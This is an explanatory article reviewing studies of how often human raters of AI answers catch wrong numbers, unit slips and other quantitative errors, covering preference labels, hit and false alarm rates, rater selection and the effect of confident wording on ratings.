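# How well human raters catch wrong numbers in AI answers

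## How model answers are rated, and what counts as a wrong number

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge the models' answers. They use these judgements to train the next version of a model and to decide which of two models is better. The people who judge the answers are called raters, though some papers call them annotators, labellers or evaluators. Many of the answers contain a quantitative claim, meaning a statement whose truth depends on a number, a unit, a calculation or a comparison of sizes, such as a statement about a dose, a loan payment or the running cost of an appliance. A rater can often see at a glance that an answer is rude or off the point, but spotting a wrong number takes some work because it looks much like a right one.

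There is little direct evidence on how often raters check the numbers in an answer. Most studies count all factual or technical errors together. Few report wrong numbers separately, and even fewer report wrong units separately.

### From a rating to training data

Suppose a user asks what it costs to run a 3 kW heater for 8 hours a day over 30 days, with electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The heater uses 3 × 8 × 30 = 720 kWh, which costs 720 × $0.15 = $108. The developer has the model answer this prompt twice, and the answers differ because the model's word choice is partly random. One gives 720 kWh and $108 in two lines. The other gives 620 kWh and $93, sets out its working under headings and adds some tips on insulation. A rater picks the second. The developer now has a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label marking the one the rater preferred.

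Developers use a large collection of such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, higher for the sort of answer that raters choose. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process at OpenAI, where contractors rate several sampled outputs. No step in this process checks a calculation such as 3 × 8 × 30 unless the rater does so.

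Rating forms vary. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work on Claude, that has no tie, so the rater must favor one answer. Lambert says almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This loses a lot of information. If both heater answers say 620 kWh, the label records which one read better and nothing about the number. If only one does, the label combines the effect of the number with the effects of length, tone, layout and anything else that influenced the rater.

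Developers and the vendors who supply raters also agree on detailed written instructions, which Lambert says people outside the laboratory normally don't see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. So for most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell whether raters were told to check figures or had time to do so.

### Who rates, and in what format

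Crowdworkers sign up through an open online platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, usually with no check of what they know about the subject. Domain experts have training or work experience in the subject of the answer they are rating. Many paid raters fall between these two groups. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues asked to review computer code came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example, but they sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Ordinary users also rate answers, by pressing a thumbs-up button or by voting on Arena, a public site that shows two models' answers side by side.

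For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. All ten described the choice of raters as a key decision, and seven said cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

A rater can also mark the errors in a single answer instead of choosing between two. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had Mechanical Turk workers do this for computer-written basketball reports of about 290 words each. The workers marked every false statement, supplied a correction, and put the error in a category: wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, misleading context, not checkable, or other. Eighteen workers attempted a qualifying test, which required finding 70% of the known errors in a sample report. Ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and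 one passed but took no further work. The remaining three all played or watched basketball regularly. They found 418 errors in 21 reports, 184 of them wrong numbers. Each report cost roughly $30 to check and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

Error marking shows where an answer is wrong, which a preference label does not. It is also slow and expensive, and Lambert notes that developers seldom use such fine-grained feedback extensively. Raters can still be unsure what to count. If a report gives one player's points and rebounds to another player, they could mark either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told raters to choose the marking with the fewest mistakes, so their raters would mark the name and record no wrong numbers.

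### Sorting errors by the check each one needs

Number errors differ in what a rater must do to find them. The heater question can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | What the answer says | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 620 kWh instead of 720 kWh | A calculator |
| Unit slip | 720 kW instead of 720 kWh | A check of the units |
| Scale slip | $1.08, from reading the tariff as 0.15 cents | The tariff in the prompt, then a calculator |
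| Source error | $108, when the true tariff is $0.25 and the cost $180 | A lookup of the tariff |
| Modelling error | $108, when the thermostat runs the heater half the time and the cost is $54 | Knowledge of how heaters work |

Only the arithmetic slip falls to a calculator with no further thought. For the unit slip an ordinary calculator shows 720 and is no help. The rater has to know that a kilowatt measures how fast the heater uses energy and a kilowatt-hour how much it has used, or else needs software that carries units through the sum. With the scale slip, everything depends on where the rater starts. Someone who retraces the answer's own working gets 720 × $0.0015 = $1.08 and finds it in order, while someone who starts from the prompt gets $108. (A third rater might do no sum at all and simply doubt that anyone heats a room for a month on a dollar.)

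To catch the source error, a rater needs an electricity bill or the supplier's price list. If the user gave no tariff and the model supplied $0.15, that is plainly an error. If the user mistakenly typed $0.15, the verdict depends on whether raters mark statements that are false in the world or statements that the input data do not support. Thomson and Reiter faced the same choice and marked statements that are false in the world, because they thought users care about that. Either rule is defensible for the heater answer, but the choice changes the gold label, which is the verdict that researchers treat as correct when they score a rater.

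Neither tool reveals the modelling error, because the heater's 3 kW rating, the tariff and the multiplication are all correct. To catch it, the rater has to know that a thermostat cuts the power once the room is warm, and to question whether 8 hours of heating means 8 hours at full power. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an example from business databases. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, and a sensible-looking query returns 2. The query counts correctly, but the true answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago.

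Some evidence that this sorting matches real differences comes from medicine. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, gave language models 940 clinical calculations and sorted the mistakes by cause. They then let the models write code for a computer to run, or fetch the right formula from a library, or both. These are the counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Cause of the mistake | No tools | Running code | Formula lookup | Both |
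|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Running code removed most of the arithmetic mistakes but very few of the unit conversion mistakes. A typical unit mistake was to treat a blood value of 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre, which code doesn't catch because the calculation runs either way. Looking up the formula reduced formula mistakes and, to a lesser degree, unit mistakes. Most mistakes about clinical meaning remained. The model used these tools, whereas a rater would be checking someone else's answer. A language model also sorted the mistakes by type, agreeing with experts 73% to 90% of the time depending on the type. Even with these limits, the pattern fits the heater example.

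How common each type is depends heavily on the questions. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, tested five chatbots from October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations. Of the errors, 34.7% involved rounding or precision, 33.4% were calculation mistakes, 13.4% came from a wrong method and 11.8% from a wrong assumption. Unit errors came to 0.0%, but this understates them, because the scorers converted answers to standard units before marking them, and their own example of a "wrong assumption" is a failure to convert a temperature to kelvins. Most of the team work for a company that makes online calculators. For mathematics problems, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 230 errors of logic and 185 of misunderstanding the problem, but only 61 plain miscalculations. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives an example of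 a plain miscalculation, in which a model added 4+3+2+1+5+3+4+6 and got 32 instead of 28.

Studies also differ on how far off a number must be before it counts as wrong. Herambourg and colleagues required an exact match to the displayed digits, so a body mass index of 31.8 failed where the calculator showed 31.9. The medical test that Wang and colleagues revised had allowed 5% either way, which would accept any price from $102.60 to $113.40 for the heater. It also checked only the final figure. When Wang and colleagues cleaned the data and graded the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic separately, under a tighter tolerance, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. A final number can be right even when the working is wrong, so the instructions also have to say whether raters should object to that.

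### Hit rate, miss rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a rater catches errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags, and the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the rater wrongly flags. (Papers that count accepting an answer as the positive verdict call the miss rate the "false positive rate", so it pays to check which way round a paper is counting.)

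Take 100 answers of which 20 are wrong, and a rater with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The rater flags 20 answers, including 8 that are correct, and 8 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong. Checking therefore cuts the share of wrong answers from one in five to one in ten among those accepted, but also discards 8 good ones. The rater's verdict is right 84 times in 100, only 4 more than if the rater had accepted everything unread.

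The rater also happens to flag exactly as many answers as are really wrong, which can be misleading. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a real case in which a language model, Zephyr, rated tweets for hate speech. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, exactly the true share. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the two kinds of error cancelled out in the total.

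The share of flags that are correct depends on how many answers are wrong. If only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, the same rater catches 3 of them and raises 9 or 10 false alarms, so about three flags in four are mistaken. The hit rate may also fall as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. The students missed a larger share of cancerous cells as those cells became scarcer, and missed 51.1% of them when only one cell in ten was cancerous. Sorting cell images is very different from checking numbers in AI answers, but if raters behave similarly in both, a hit rate from a test in which half the answers are wrong will overstate the share of errors they catch when few answers are wrong.

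### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Calculating a hit rate requires gold labels, which are expensive. Agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict, requires only a second rater, so most projects report it. But raters can agree and still be wrong. Three raters who all check the multiplication and all forget the thermostat will agree perfectly that the heater costs $108. In the terms of measurement theory, Harvey and colleagues explain, agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that a measurement repeats, but not of validity, meaning that it is correct. Several of their interviewees knew this but still reported agreement because reviewers expect to see it.

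Raters can agree without reading the answers. If two raters each independently accept a random 95% of answers, they will give the same verdict about 90% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, but they don't detect raters who agree because they all made the same mistake.

Crowdworkers can agree with one another but not with experts, as they do in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07 with the experts'. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings of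 summaries on the same four qualities and finds agreement near zero on two and below zero on the other two. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 out of 5 for every quality, while the experts' most common score varied from one quality to another. These findings are not specific to numbers, and Narayanan notes that the result shows the two panels are not interchangeable, without showing that either is right.

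A majority vote among raters helps less than it seems to. If each rater independently catches an error with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.65, a small gain. For an error that most raters overlook, say with *p* = 0.3, it is 0.22, which is worse than a single rater. Epping and colleagues saw this effect with the rarest cancerous cells, where adding votes raised the miss rate. A rater with a calculator will probably catch most arithmetic slips but may well miss most modelling errors.

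Gold labels often come from agreement among raters. Thomson and Reiter used the majority view of three raters. For 42 of the 184 wrong numbers, one of the three had marked nothing, and inspection showed that this rater had usually just missed the error. The majority rule kept those errors in the gold standard. But it would also have excluded any error that two of the three overlooked, and a later rater who spotted it would have been scored as raising a false alarm. Experts disagree too, as when two of them checked 46 of the medical calculations for Wang and colleagues and agreed on whether the formula was right 84.8% of the time.

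### Seeded errors and natural errors

Researchers can get around the gold label problem by inserting errors on purpose, so that they know what a rater should find. These are called seeded errors, while errors the model made by itself are natural errors. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used both in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked raters to look for flaws in ordinary summaries and in summaries that people had written to be misleading in a particular, recorded way. They could calculate a hit rate only for the misleading summaries, because each had a known flaw. For the ordinary ones, they could count the flaws that raters found but didn't know how many there were in total.

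Seeded errors also need checking. For *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors into scientific papers, and human reviewers judged 90% of one model's insertions and 97% of another's to be real errors. If a tenth of the seeded errors are not real errors, a perfect rater will appear to miss a tenth of them. An answer may also have contained an unnoticed error before seeding, and a rater who finds that error gets no credit.

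The share of planted errors that raters catch depends on which errors the researchers choose to plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems and not people, reports that detection generally rose as the inserted errors went from subtle to blatant. The kind of error matters too. Changing 720 to 620 takes a second, but planting a thermostat error means rewriting the question, so test sets can easily fill up with errors that a calculator would catch. Venkat and Anjali, who work for a company that builds question-answering software for databases, tested an automatic checker on both planted errors and the model's own. It withheld all 60 answers with a planted wrong number, but only 43.7% of the 410 wrong answers that the model had produced unaided. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. The checker looks for numbers that match nothing in the database, as was the case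 with the planted ones, whereas the model's own errors were more often correct sums over the wrong data.

Seeded errors are not always easier to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They asked the contractors to confirm that an AI critic, a model that points out possible errors to help a human rater, missed each bug at least once in three tries. Those bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones in the same study, but the natural ones came from answers in which an earlier rater had already spotted a clear problem. Studies often collect natural errors this way, which leaves out every error that nobody noticed.

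## How often raters catch wrong numbers

Measured hit rates range from about 15% to above 90%. Raters do best when they know they are looking for errors, have easy access to the correct figures and spend a long time on each text, and worst when they are using an answer for their own purposes. Only Thomson and Reiter's basketball studies give a hit rate for wrong numbers specifically. The other rates cover all kinds of factual or technical errors.

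### Three screened workers with the statistics to hand

Thomson and Reiter gave their three crowdworkers nearly ideal conditions for rating. They earned $8 per report, or roughly $20 an hour if a report takes 25 minutes. They could consult the box score (a table of every player's statistics for the game) and any other website they knew. They also had good reason to expect mistakes, because the reports came from systems that other researchers had built between 2017 and 2020, which made about 20 errors per report.

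The gold label, set by a majority of three workers, marks 184 numbers as wrong. For 42 of these, one of the three missed the error. The workers made 3 × 184 = 552 individual judgements on these numbers, so their miss rate was 7.6% and their hit rate about 92%.

The true miss rate was probably higher, because the majority rule leaves out any wrong number that two workers missed. If each worker independently misses any given wrong number with probability *m*, then among the numbers that at least two workers catch, the share with exactly one miss is 3*m*/(1 + 2*m*). Setting this share equal to 42/184 gives an *m* of about 9% and implies that the majority rule left out only about four wrong numbers.

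It is optimistic, though, to assume that the workers missed errors independently. If some numbers were hard for everyone, perhaps because they needed several sums, the workers would have missed the same ones and the count would look the same.

Thomson and Reiter also read all 21 reports, spending 20 to 30 minutes on each, and marked much the same errors as the workers had. So there probably weren't many wrong numbers that everyone missed, unless the researchers had the same blind spots as the workers. A few of the 42 blanks may also have been real disagreements rather than oversights, which would lower the miss rate a little. A miss rate of around one in ten seems a fair estimate. The published counts start from errors that most of the workers marked, so they don't show how often a worker objected to a correct number (the false alarm rate).

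### One rater working alone

Each of the three workers also cast one of the votes that set the gold label, so comparing their marks with it overstates their accuracy. A competition the following year avoided this problem. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, had three workers mark up 90 basketball reports under the same protocol and kept 30 of the reports to test other teams' methods of finding errors. In the best entry, from Laval University, software highlighted passages that looked wrong, and a single human rater then marked the errors with those highlights in view.

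This rater caught 86.2% of the wrong numbers in the gold label and missed 13.8%. Of the numbers the rater marked as wrong, 88.1% were in the gold label. The highlighting software alone found 44.2% of the wrong numbers, and only 35.1% of its number highlights were correct. The rater must therefore have found at least 42 of every 100 wrong numbers without a highlight. The rater also worked much faster than the three workers had.

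The scoring rules explain part of the 13.8%. In *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, Reiter and Thomson (2020) planned to count a wrong number towards the competition's hit rate for numbers only if the rater also classified it as a number error. A sentence can also have more than one reasonable correction. One report gave 22 points, six rebounds and five assists to a player with the garbled name "Dwyane Dragic". Two workers changed the name to Goran Dragic and corrected three of the numbers. The third changed it to Lou Williams and had to correct seven. All three noticed that the sentence was wrong, but a later rater who thought of Williams would be scored as raising several false alarms.

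The 86% figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from one rater, who had help from software, and covers a single sport. But the rater had no part in setting the gold label, which is a strength.

### Which errors they missed

Both basketball studies allow a comparison between kinds of error. In the table, the first miss rate is the lower bound from the 2020 study, and the second comes from the single rater in the 2021 study.

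| Kind of error | Errors in 2020 | One worker marked nothing | Miss rate, 2020 (at least) | Miss rate, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 105 | 21 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Number | 184 | 42 | 7.6% | 13.8% |
| Word | 80 | 27 | 11.3% | 32.1% |
| Misleading context | 19 | 9 | 15.8% | 25.0% |

Wrong numbers were the second easiest errors to catch, after wrong names. But many "word" errors are also claims about quantities. Saying that a team "out-scored" its opponent compares two numbers, as do most uses of "led". A "double-double" means ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. Thomson and Reiter class these as word errors because the mistake is in the word, not in a figure. In the 60 reports they released for developing methods, "led" accounted for 40 of the 334 word errors and "double-double" for 23.

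Some of the higher miss rate for words must come from vague ones, such as a "strong" first half, on which raters can reasonably disagree. "Led" is also vague, since one player may score the most points while another plays the better game overall. But a rater who checks only the figures will miss some clear mistakes, such as one report's description of the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28".

Those 60 reports contained 474 wrong numbers, at least 190 of which had no digits. The systems had spelled out 130 as words, 26 were ordinals such as "third", and 34 were "a" or "an" used to mean one.

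How the system produced a number also matters. Thomson and Reiter distinguish numbers that a system copied wrongly from the data, such as a player's points, from numbers that it had to calculate, such as a half-time score. Both kinds of mistake were common, but Thomson and Reiter don't report how often raters caught each kind. A rater can check a player's points with one look at the box score, while checking a half-time score means adding up two quarters for each team. Checking a player's average for the season so far would mean going through every earlier game. Thomson and Reiter told workers to look at no more than four earlier games, so workers marked such claims "not checkable".

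The single rater in 2021 flagged only 23.7% of the not-checkable statements, most of which were complicated statistics of this sort. A flag in this category means the rater could not verify the statement, so 23.7% isn't the share of wrong numbers caught. But the rater failed to flag about three in four of the statements that took the most work to verify.

None of the studies cited here measures unit errors separately. Thomson and Reiter would presumably class the "720 kW" in the heater answer as a wrong word, because the number itself is right. Their rates for words are a poor guide to how often a rater would spot it, since basketball reports use few units other than points and minutes.

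The order of difficulty may be different for software. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested whether 20 language models could find 12 errors planted in a spreadsheet about a computer chip factory. The most advanced models generally noticed formulas that pointed to the wrong cell, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors, but many models missed figures that were obviously out of line with their neighbours. The test covered mid-2025 models and not people, but it is a reason not to assume that a person and a program will miss the same errors.

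### Students judging physics answers

Students with some training in the subject reached a similar hit rate on a smaller task. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions, each with an answer and a brief explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two of the four answers were wrong according to the tests' answer keys. Deutsch and Oca asked the students to say whether each solution was correct, without using AI tools. Every student had taken, or was taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism.

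The students rejected wrong answers in 70 of 76 judgements, a hit rate of 92.1%. They also rejected correct answers in 16 of 76 judgements, a false alarm rate of 21.1%. On one electricity question, 12 of the 38 students rejected a correct answer. Deutsch and Oca write at one point that the students were worse at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, but their counts show the opposite. Students who used AI more often tended to judge less accurately, with a rank correlation of −0.36.

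These questions test basic concepts and don't require calculations, so the result is about technical errors rather than wrong numbers. The survey included only two wrong answers, and GPT-5.1 made both mistakes on most attempts. Half the answers in the survey were wrong. If only 5 in 100 had been wrong, and raters had flagged wrong and correct answers at the rates seen here, about four in five flags would have been mistaken.

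### Two minutes per text

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, also hired crowdworkers and tested them first, but asked for much quicker work. The workers marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from tables of data, and they could see the data beside the text. To qualify, they had to read a tutorial and mark five sample texts, and 50 of 230 passed. In the main task, workers spent an average of 129 seconds on each text of about 118 words.

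That is 1.1 seconds per word, compared with about 5 seconds per word for the basketball reports. Kasner and colleagues put the cost at about 50 cents per text, while Thomson and Reiter paid each worker $8 for a text about two and a half times as long.

Kasner and colleagues then checked 108 of the workers' marks by hand:

| Verdict on the mark | Number of marks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
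| Real problem, wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Undecidable | 7 |

They report that 45.3% of the flags were correct. The comparable basketball figure is the single rater's 88.1%, which also measures the share of flags that were right, not the 92% hit rate. The gap is still large, but it narrows if a flag in the wrong category counts as a catch. Counted that way, 70 of the 108 flags, or 65%, pointed to a real problem.

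All 108 marks came from the forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The same study covers translation errors and propaganda techniques, but Kasner and colleagues did not recheck the human marks for those. The 108 marks also do not all concern facts. Workers could mark a passage as contradicting the data, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive or otherwise faulty. When Kasner and colleagues checked the marks made by language models, they took equal numbers from each category. If they chose the human marks in the same way, about half of the 108 concern incoherent, repetitive or otherwise faulty writing. The study gives no separate figure for wrong numbers.

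The gold label was also less certain than the basketball one. Seven of the researchers marked 12 of the texts themselves, and their marks overlapped at only 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. A different researcher might have accepted some of the 31 "incorrect" marks.

The study gives no hit rate, but it does give a rough indication of how much people miss. Kasner and colleagues took the models' marks that they had judged correct and found that human annotators had marked 51% of the same text, or 24% if the category also had to match. These figures combine the data-based texts with the propaganda task, where the annotators were experts, so they aren't a clean measure of what crowdworkers overlook.

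### Claims with little or nothing to check against

In all the studies described so far, the raters had the data in front of them or could work out the answer themselves. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested raters without either advantage. They recruited 90 crowdworkers whose jobs involved data analysis and showed each of them ten statements about visitors to an online shop, taken from a chatbot's analysis. Four of the statements contained deliberately planted errors.

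Two of the errors misreported a correct result. In one, the data showed 1,844 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, but the statement gave the figure as "over 2,000 times". The other two errors came from an analysis that left out a step. In one of these, the statement gave email's share of visits among people aged 45 to 70 as 45%, which was the share for all ages.

Thirty participants saw only the statements. Another thirty also saw the Python code behind them and its output. The last thirty saw the steps of the analysis in plain form, with every error highlighted in red. All ninety participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The session lasted about 24 minutes, including the questionnaires.

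| What participants saw | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | +1.11 | +1.63 |
| Statements and code | +2.40 | +0.03 |
| Statements and analysis steps, errors in red | +2.79 | −2.17 |

Participants who saw only the statements rated the false ones slightly higher than the true ones. The difference may only reflect which statements Law and colleagues chose to alter, but these participants clearly had no way to tell true from false. Still, they leaned towards believing the statements, even though they could have chosen the middle of the scale.

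Code brought the average for false statements down to almost zero. That average could come from people who caught half of the errors or from people who were unsure about all of them, so it doesn't amount to a hit rate of 50%. Sixteen of the thirty participants had no coding experience or were beginners. One of them concluded that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations". This was true for the missing step. The code did print 45%, and the only sign of the error was that no line selected the right age group. This error resembles the thermostat error in the heater answer. Law and colleagues averaged over all four errors, so their results don't show whether people missed this kind more often than the misreported result.

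The third group's low ratings say little about human checking, because the software had already found the errors for them.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

A rater may also notice an error and let it pass. In an experiment from *Is That Clear?* (2026), people read a language model's answers, some of which contained planted faults. Participants said they had noticed the planted fault in 50% of the faulty answers, or in 40% when the model had asked them clarifying questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The faults were not specifically numerical.

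When participants had noticed the fault, they named it in their request 72% of the time, but they still agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. When they only suspected something was wrong, they agreed with it 90% of the time, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%). If raters treat numbers the same way, a vague feeling that $1.08 is very little for a month's heating will seldom change the verdict unless the rater works out what is wrong with the figure.

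The hit rate depends on what researchers count as a catch. Participants whom the model had asked clarifying questions reported 23% of the faults close to the subject of a question, but said they had noticed 37%. They reported 37% of the other faults and said they had noticed 43%.

### Learners who rely on the answer

Learners have good reason to want correct answers but are poorly equipped to judge them. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article in Stevens News, published by Li's university. Participants had an online textbook and a search engine, and every chatbot reply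 had a button for reporting a problem. The researchers told them to report any issue they noticed and paid them a small bonus for doing so.

On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, the lowest rate among these studies. The planted errors served as the gold label, but it is unclear how many involved numbers.

Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but they can't have noticed most of them. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The gap would not be so large if learners had recognized most of the wrong explanations.

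Learners varied a good deal around the 15% average. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, while those with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported them less often. In a second experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made the chatbot less wordy. Learners then detected more of the errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they did not consult other resources more often.

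Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve mathematics problems. One group received correct feedback from a language model, the second feedback that was wrong half the time, the third only wrong feedback, and the fourth none. Learners judged the feedback less accurate the more errors it contained, and those who had known more at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback.

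The group with only wrong feedback also learned more than the group with none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and spent longer working out what. That is plausible, since they took more time and reported more confusion. But errors on every problem are easier to notice than an occasional error, and the group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no such gain. The study measured how accurate the feedback seemed overall, so it doesn't show what share of individual errors learners caught.

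The two results are therefore compatible. The learners in Li and colleagues' study were new to the subject and had come to rely on the chatbot, and they mostly believed its errors. Raters should be more alert, because their job is to judge answers rather than use them. Still, the learners had a textbook, a search engine and a bonus, so the 15% is a warning that access to reference material may achieve little by itself.

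### Whether non-experts can check numbers

Some non-experts can check numbers. In 2020, Thomson and Reiter's three workers caught about nine in ten wrong numbers, though they were not domain experts and only followed or played basketball in their spare time. But they were not typical crowdworkers. Thomson and Reiter had received hasty or empty work in earlier trials, and they say this stopped once they admitted only highly rated workers with an American bachelor's degree.

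The qualifying test shows how much depends on selection. Suppose that the ten applicants who made no effort found nothing, that the four who tried and failed each found just under the required 70% of the errors, and that the four who passed found every one. Even on those generous terms, the eighteen applicants together would have found less than 38% of the errors. An unscreened crowd would therefore have done far worse than the 92% on the same kind of text, with the same box scores available. (The test covered errors of every kind and not only numbers.)

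Lack of effort seems to have been a bigger obstacle than lack of ability. Eight of the eighteen applicants tried, and four of those passed. The overall pass rate, four in eighteen, is nearly identical to the 22% that Kasner and colleagues found among their 230 applicants. The two tests used different scoring and pass marks, so the match may be a coincidence. Both results suggest that a developer who recruits from an open platform without a test will mostly get people who wouldn't have passed one.

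There is also a limit to how far the basketball result extends. The workers could look up most of the numbers on a public web page, and they knew what the columns meant. Someone who follows basketball knows, for example, that a half-time score is the sum of two quarters. Thomson and Reiter write that Mechanical Turk workers probably could not do the job in a specialised field such as medicine. A worker who has never prescribed a drug may not know that the right dose depends on the patient's kidney function, and so have no reason to look for the figure that would show the dose to be wrong.

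## Why fluent answers hide wrong numbers

Raters who don't check a number still have to rate the answer, so they rely on cues such as tone, length, grammar and exact-looking figures, which are quicker to judge than a calculation is to redo. Researchers have tested each of these cues by varying it and measuring how people's ratings change. Almost none of this work looks at wrong numbers separately, so most of the results concern factual errors in general.

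### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. For others, they added one to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error and treated those labels as the expert verdict.

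| Tone of the answers | Crowd found a factual error in | Researchers found one in | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the confident ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The last column gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors the crowd caught, because some of the crowd's flags may have been on answers that the researchers thought correct. Even if every flag was right, the crowd caught only about one in ten of the errors in confident answers.

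Hosking and colleagues' percentages rest on small samples. They spread their 300 examples over five versions of the instructions (the other two asked for simple or complex language), which leaves at most about 60 answers per tone. Since 24.6% of 60 is only about 15 answers, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. They suggest that cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But none of this could plausibly produce a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

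Lack of time probably explains why the crowd's rates were low for every tone. Workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median of over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

Tone also affected how often workers caught errors they could find without looking anything up. Workers separately marked answers that misrepresented the prompt, such as a summary that changed a fact in the article, which they could check by comparing two texts on the screen. They found such errors in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of confident ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%. Misreading the tariff in the heater question, which turned $108 into $1.08, is this kind of error.

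More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores. A different group of workers scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with a third group's ratings of how assertive the answers were. Linguistic complexity correlated with quality at 0.53. Neither correlation establishes the direction of cause, since a good answer may simply seem more assertive.

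Factual errors had little effect on the overall score. In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much the score fell when crowd workers had marked each type of error. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Different workers marked the errors and gave the scores, so the scorers may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded.

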